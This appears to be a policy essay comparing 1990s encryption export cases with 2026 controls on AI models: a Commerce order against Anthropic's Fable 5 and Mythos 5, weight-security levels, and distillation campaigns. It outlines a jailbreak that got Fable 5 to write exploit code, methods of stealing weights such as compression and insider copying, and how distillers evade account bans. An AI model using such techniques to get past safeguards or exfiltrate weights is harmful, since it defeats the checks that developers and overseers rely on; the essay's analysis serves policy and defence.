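
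### Bernstein and Junger in court

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. He built it around a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint, partly to mock rules that restricted the export of encryption but not of hash functions. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, an English description of it and his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

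A district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce's new rules still required a licence, and Patel struck them down too. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

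The majority held that encryption source code was speech because cryptographers wrote it to explain methods to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It was still protected even though a computer could also run it. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes speakers get official permission before speaking. American courts allow this only with strict safeguards, including a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the 90-day deadline no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

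The ruling was narrow. The majority said that much software is not expressive and took no position on object code. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented because he thought the majority had misunderstood what the exports were for. He wrote that few people can read encryption code and that most who obtain it only want to keep their messages secret, so exporting it is more like handing over a tool than making a speech.

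Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 Commerce Department officials told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print but would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing the same programs. The State Department had drawn the same distinction before Commerce took over the controls. As the Ninth Circuit noted, Commerce had also reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so the department evidently understood the weakness of the print exemption.

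Junger lost in the trial court, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. What the code does matters only when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting the code. National security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". That would be hard to show for a program already on foreign servers. The Sixth Circuit did not apply this test to Junger's programs. The rules had changed again in January 2000, so it sent the case back to the trial court.

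In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion in his favor. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the case returned to Patel. Bernstein continued because, according to the mailing list Politech, cryptographers still had to send their software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners. At a hearing in 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the rules. As Bernstein recounted in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Patel relied on those promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. LinuxSecurity's *the bernstein cryptography case is dismissed* quotes Junger as saying that his own case had become the leading one. Junger's case establishes that source code is protected speech, but not that the export controls were unlawful.

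### Why the controls loosened

The government relaxed the controls in stages. The 1996 transfer took most encryption off the munitions list, but exporters still needed a licence. The rules of 14 January 2000 effectively lifted the restrictions on exporting publicly available source code and let companies sell most retail encryption products abroad after a government review.

Copying and foreign supply were probably not the main reasons the government relaxed its export controls on encryption. After PGP had circulated abroad for years, the government was still defending the controls in court. American export rules normally exempted software that was already available from foreign sources, but the Commerce Department withheld that exemption from encryption. Officials had evidently considered the foreign-supply argument and were willing to keep controls that could not fully stop encryption from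 spreading abroad.

The court cases fit the timing better. The new rules came less than four months after the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case, and they freed the kind of code at issue in it. Ian Grigg, quoted in Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project*, called the change a "tactical withdrawal" from a position the government could not defend. The change ended Karn's suit and spared the government a larger-panel ruling that might have bound it for decades. But the government might have won the rehearing, and Bernstein's suit did not require it to free retail products.

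Commercial pressure better explains why export controls on encryption products were relaxed. American companies wanted to sell the same software everywhere, and online shoppers needed encryption to protect their card numbers. It is difficult to judge from the companies' public statements how hard they pushed. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that software vendors felt at the mercy of export officials and had good reason not to complain openly. Most likely, pressure from companies led the government to relax the controls on products and lawsuits led it to relax those on published code, while copying and foreign supply made both changes easier to concede.

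While they lasted, the controls affected what people abroad could buy. Financial Cryptography recalls that most American firms sold weakened versions to their overseas customers. Firms usually weakened encryption by shortening the key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all, and every extra bit doubles the number. Since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, the controls probably kept a lot of foreign traffic readable for several years, though only the intelligence agencies would know how much.

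The controls also held back individuals subject to American law. Junger said he had censored his own work. Zimmermann left Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP, out of his 1994 acknowledgements because Finney lived in the United States, where prosecutors could easily reach him. But the investigation made PGP famous, and Zimmermann thought it had helped the program spread. The government could control companies and residents fairly well, but it had almost no power over a file that had left the country.

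### Are model weights speech?

An American law restricting who may publish model weights would raise the questions that the encryption cases left open. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The Bernstein opinion suggests that these might be clear criteria, a firm deadline and an appeal to a judge. Such protections would be a small burden on the government compared with losing the whole licensing system in court several years later.

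One argument against treating weights as speech is that programmers write source code for other people to read, whereas training sets weights automatically, and an engineer could not tell what a single weight was for by looking at it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as machine-readable instructions. That makes them closer to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit took no position. Nelson's dissent also applies better to weights than to Snuffle, because nearly everyone who downloads a model wants to run it.

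On the other side, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it concedes this is contestable. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. Part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might also apply to model weights. The court valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the author's claims, and researchers can use published weights to check claims about a model. The comparison to a musical score is weaker, because people can't read weights in the way a musician can read a score.

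Some writers take positions in between. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so its answers are hard to treat as messages from one person to another, but the article does not rule out some constitutional protection for weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they still classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that the Supreme Court has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

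A ruling that weights are speech would not put them beyond regulation. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The Sixth Circuit's test could also permit a restriction on weights, but only with evidence that it reduced a real harm. The government could make that case most easily before a model's release. Once thousands of people had the file, the government would have to explain what a ban on further copies could still prevent.

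The comparison with encryption is also weaker in practice. A terabyte of weights, printed at two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page, would fill 400 million pages, more than 60,000 times the length of PGP 5.0. An exemption for printed weights would therefore not weaken the controls, because nobody could use it to make a legal copy abroad.

Hardware makes a bigger difference. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so anyone with a copy could use it. The Clinton administration tried to govern encryption through hardware with Clipper, a telephone chip whose keys the government would hold, but people who distrusted the chip could use PGP instead. Users of the largest AI models have no such way around chip controls, though users of smaller models often do.

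Volunteers around the world developed PGP with no funding, while only a few wealthy companies can train a leading AI model. These companies have offices, customers and export business to lose, as did the software firms that sold weakened encryption abroad because the law required it. A rule requiring them to get a license before releasing a model would therefore resemble the part of the encryption controls that worked, at least until a developer somewhere publishes a comparable model.

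## Two attempts to license AI models as exports

Since the encryption cases, the United States has twice applied export law to trained AI models. In January 2025 it required licences for sending certain weights abroad but never enforced the requirement. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner used two of its models, and the company took both offline worldwide the same night.

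### The 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the weights of "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Biden's 2023 order and later in California's law. The bureau argued that advanced models could help people without specialist training design chemical or biological weapons, and could support hacking and mass surveillance.

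Sending these weights to any country required a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the control came with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain things made abroad with American technology. A developer that trained a model on American chips in another country might have needed permission to move the weights.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that weights anyone could download were exempt. A developer would have needed permission to send a private model to one Brazilian bank, but not to publish it to everyone. The exemption makes some sense, because a licence can do little about a file that is already public. But it meant the control depended on developers wanting to keep their best models private.

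The rule sorted countries into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies, including Japan, France and Canada, from the chip restrictions, capped exports to about 120 other countries, and barred exports to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured the caps in total processing performance, the unit it later used in its rule on remote access. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), data-centre companies could also apply for their own allowances, which did not count against the host country's cap. Companies headquartered in allied countries could apply for a worldwide authorisation. Companies headquartered elsewhere, except in Macau or arms-embargoed countries, could apply for one country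 at a time.

The control on weights depended on who received them, because a cap would make no sense for files that anyone can copy. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* lists new licence exceptions that covered weights as well as chips. One of the exceptions favoured companies headquartered in the allied countries.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in its rule on remote use of chips, where it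 confirmed that nobody had ever enforced the old one. Because the control on weights went unenforced for its 22 months in the regulations, it provides no evidence of how well such a licence would work.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

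Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied inside the United States as well as abroad,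 and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer suing over the order. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

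Company staff and officials then held talks almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. It did not mention Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

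On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

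### A cyber weapon or routine bug-finding

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration also blamed Anthropic for its response. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable, and the export order as a last resort. Separately, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

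Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it had uncovered minor and already known. Anthropic later tried the Amazon exercise on eight other models, and all of them produced the same demonstration of the exploit. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept nothing in the Amazon report from Chinese intelligence.

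The two accounts are partly compatible. Even a trivial exploit can show that somebody has got past a filter, and Fable 5's filters restricted a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also expected somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. A cautious official might not want to wait for that. But the company says that government testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to argue that the old ones justified an emergency. The government published no technical evidence.

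Other motives are hard to rule out. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the administration reportedly had no plans to issue one for other companies' models with similar abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

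Anthropic complained that the order came without a transparent process or specific technical reasons. It did not object to government control as such. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block the release of dangerous models, based on independent assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those concerned particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of Lutnick's letter as unprecedented.

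Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds, one of which is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that section before. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice that the act requires before Commerce identifies such a technology (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026)).

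The other ground is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for such a risk, given what Mythos can reportedly do. But a risk involving particular countries does little to justify an order that applied to every foreigner.

### Is an answer an export?

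Both grounds require an export or a transfer, and using a hosted model may involve neither. A developer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to check a contract gets back a page of text, but never receives the weights or sees the code that runs them.

The question also arises inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American firm may need a licence to show controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office. The rule's reach therefore depends heavily on what counts as a release.

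If model weights are controlled at all, a foreign employee of Anthropic who can open the weights file probably receives controlled technology. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. It would not affect customers, because the file stays on the company's servers.

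Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat customers' use of a model as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

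The essay answers with an analogy to machine-readable object code, which the rule on deemed exports excludes even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to source code. The analogy is legally sound but may give too little weight to distillation, which companies already practise on a large scale. However, because distillation takes an enormous number of answers and the developer in Toronto asked for only one, concern about it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on any use.

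Rozenshtein also raises the theory that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain other things, so detailed instructions for operating a hacking tool might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only a small share of what people ask a model to do, and Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers.

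### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS had also given the industry reason to think that remote use was not an export. In a January 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing power does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer, and that it need not ask about customers' nationality. In 2011 BIS reasoned similarly that cloud companies did not need deemed-export licences for their foreign technicians just because customers had stored controlled data on the machines. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) noted that the early opinions covered only a few situations and left customers, not providers, responsible for compliance.

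The third opinion covers the case closest to a hosted AI model, because the provider supplied the software as well as the machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered foreign users who run a program on an American server without downloading it, and found no export of software. This applied even to foreign governments using certain encryption products that they would have needed a licence to download. Two decades after Karn's floppy disk, the government was still regulating possession of a copy, and these users never received one.

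These opinions weaken the case for the 2026 order but don't settle it. BIS limited its 2009 answer to the facts it had been given, and in 2014 it conceded that there "may be export of technology in this context", even without an export of software. A government lawyer could start from that concession but would still have to explain which technology the developer in Toronto received.

The 2009 opinion also describes a narrower power to require a licence from an American provider, even for a service that is not an export, if the provider knows that the service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. That power could apply to a hosted model in particular cases, but it depends on the provider knowing what a customer is doing, so it could hardly support a ban on all foreign users.

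The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act to authorize the licensing of remote use, as though existing law did not. BIS itself was more careful in November, when it restricted remote use of chips by requiring a licence to ship or transfer them, not by calling the rental an export. The department may have preferred a familiar method, but its choice suggests that the June theory had not become settled policy.

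On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable 5 into software for lawyers, sued in Washington after its developers in Canada lost access to the model. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and asked the judge to cancel the order. It also invoked the protection of informational materials, an argument related to the speech question in the encryption cases. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The judge never ruled, so Commerce could make the same claim again.

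### Why the shutdown was quick and brief

The Diffusion Rule restrained nobody in its 22 months on the books. The order to Anthropic cut off every customer, though it lasted only 18 days, mostly because it was easier to enforce. Commerce had to instruct only one company, which ran the models on its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it did not need inspectors, customs officers or help from foreign governments.

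A file of weights is a light medium by Innis's definitions, but Anthropic had kept this one in a few places and sent users only the model's answers. That made the model easier for Washington to control than a shipment of chips, which BIS may never see again after it leaves the factory. Anthropic controlled who could use something that was easy to carry, as the Egyptian scribes had, but unlike them it could also stop all use in an evening.

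Fable 5 had been available for three days before the shutdown, and anyone who had obtained exploit code or saved answers for training another model in that time still had them. The order also did not affect Kimi K2.7 or other foreign models.

The order reached far beyond its target mainly because it focused on nationality. An online service can usually estimate which country a user is in from their network address, but it cannot determine their citizenship that way. Since 2009 BIS had told cloud companies that they did not have to ask about citizenship, so Anthropic had little reason to build a system for checking it. As a result, the order cut off Americans as well as the foreigners it was meant for. The exemptions of 26 June partly fixed this by naming institutions, which are much easier to verify than the citizenship of their staff.

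Cutting everybody off also made the order hard to maintain. The encryption controls of the 1990s mostly prevented future sales, and pressure against the controls built up over years. This time, businesses lost a product they were already using overnight. European officials and other allies complained about depending on decisions in Washington. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that excessive controls push buyers towards foreign substitutes and encourage other countries to develop them. He gives encryption, night-vision equipment and communications satellites as earlier examples. Eighteen days was probably too short to move many customers permanently, but another cutoff would give them more reason to look elsewhere.

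Some of the order's effects have outlasted it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models and a share of its computing power for their research. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but a company that has just seen a competitor's models go offline may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

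This influence could last much longer than 18 days, but it is not secure. Spencer Fane points out that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for bringing the licence back and provides for no hearing or appeal, and that nobody has published the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments. A later Commerce Secretary could ignore those commitments, or a court could reject the legal theory behind the threat. The threat also works only on companies that Washington can punish, and only while they hold the sole copies of their models. If a foreign intelligence service had already stolen the weights and had the chips to run them, it could have kept using the model after the shutdown cut off Anthropic's customers.

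## Keeping unreleased weights secret

Washington could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic held the only copies. This secrecy is itself a control on weights, exercised mostly by companies. They keep their best weights secret to protect their investment, but doing so also lets them decide who uses a model, monitor its use and block some requests. Someone who steals the weights avoids these controls and the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to run it for a thousand tokens.

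Keeping unreleased weights secret depends on hardware. The weights are a file that could be sent anywhere, but they stay in the data centre as long as the company controls what leaves it.

### Slowing the file down

Barnett puts the top open models at one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy that much data in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, over a line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second. At one megabit (a million bits) a second, the same copy would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which would give security staff much longer to notice the theft.

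*Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the limits on outgoing traffic that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. The company's systems can block unusually heavy traffic that might be weights being stolen. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

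Serving customers makes such a limit harder to set. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes, so a line of one megabit a second carries about 40 answers a second, far too few for a popular service. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly. Some thought a laboratory could limit traffic without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and very disruptive.

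A thief might also compress the weights before copying them. Barnett cites a 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Shrinking the file to a tenth of its size would cut the slow copy from 93 days to about nine. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so laboratories have to control who can enter the building and what they carry.

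### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking and bribery to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
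|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Output limits built into hardware; four layers |
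| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network except when serving users; eight layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort the attacking state is willing to make. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that state agencies can run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful that the most capable governments care about most. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve.

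These levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or impractical for a company whose researchers work with the model every day. An attacker who finds a spare copy on a less secure machine can bypass all the other precautions.

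Work on SL5 has since begun. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 measures and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead. Although weights are a light medium in Innis's terms, keeping them in one place requires a lot of heavy construction. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

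### What companies promise and outsiders can check

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, is meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. It does not guarantee protection against foreign intelligence services. Anthropic says the measures include requiring two people to authorise certain actions and controlling which software staff can run. The standard is closest to RAND's SL3, although the definitions don't match exactly.

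Outsiders mostly have to guess what security level a laboratory has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a security researcher estimates the laboratories' levels because they are "not publicly stated anywhere". RAND accepts that companies have good reasons to keep some details of their defences private. But nobody can count the copies of a file that a spy may have taken the way an inspector can count the chips in a data centre.

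RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into a data centre.

There may have been more thefts than the two known from public leaks. A spy has no reason to publish a stolen file, and RAND notes that most sophisticated intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state attacks.

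A company that discovered a theft could not reliably undo it. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and that nobody has found a way to verify that all copies of a model are gone. If the thief had shared the file with only a few people, the authorities might stop it from spreading further, but they could not be sure they had succeeded.

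### Taking the answers instead of the file

The best-documented attacks of 2026 used distillation, which requires only a model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American laboratories object when a competitor does it covertly, on an industrial scale and against their terms of service.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company said three Chinese laboratories had got around this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by services that resell access. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic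 to it within 24 hours.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
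| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

They add up to about 190 million, but they cover different periods and include only what Anthropic detected, so the rise since February may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic also accused MiniMax again, along with SenseTime, without giving totals for either. Much of the traffic was meant to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, which is more useful for training another model than a bare answer.

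Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained internal code and working passwords. The forwarding sent Chinese companies' secrets to American servers at the same time as Claude's abilities were being copied.

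On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added their own accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the "core" of their development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

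### The Chinese reply and the legal dispute

China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. MiniMax apparently needed only a day to switch to a new source, which weakens the first argument.

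Alibaba did not respond to a June request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress and called distillation a common technique (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

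Some American companies are uneasy too. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse unauthorised copying with a standard method, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). A specialist told Caixin that American laboratories had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Fortune (2026) also noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case against it, which makes it slightly awkward for the company to sue others over copying.

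### How much ability passes this way

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the Chinese models gained. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the 15 trillion on which a company might train a large model. A company cannot build a leading model from that alone, because it still needs a capable model to start with and chips to train it. But a relatively small amount of well-chosen text late in training can change a model's behaviour a lot, and Alibaba evidently thought the answers were valuable enough to use thousands of fake accounts to get them.

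Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports finding that a distilled model could help people acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not pass to the copy. Anthropic published no measurements with these findings and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

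The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development, also has gaps. Their list of sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1, so DeepSeek could at most have used them for later versions. The advisory also attributes Moonshot's Kimi K3 partly to "significant" data from Fable 5. But because of the shutdown in June, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to create one. After K3's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

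On this evidence, distillation probably helps Chinese laboratories stay closer to the American ones than they otherwise would. How much closer is unknown.

Defences seem to push distillers to other accounts and models more than they stop them. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity and bans thousands of accounts. After it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 because of the model's stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. The agencies suggest that companies should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, though an honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers.

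Records of other people's conversations with a model are harder still to protect. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such records from data vendors, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to close than direct attacks. The title of Uren (2026), *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is more pessimistic. Restricting access to a model has worked better so far. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but a company that sold all its models this way would have few customers.

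### How long secrecy lasts and whom it binds

A model's weights stay secret only until the first successful theft. Unlike smuggled chips, stolen weights don't wear out, and the thief can train them further or remove the model's safeguards.

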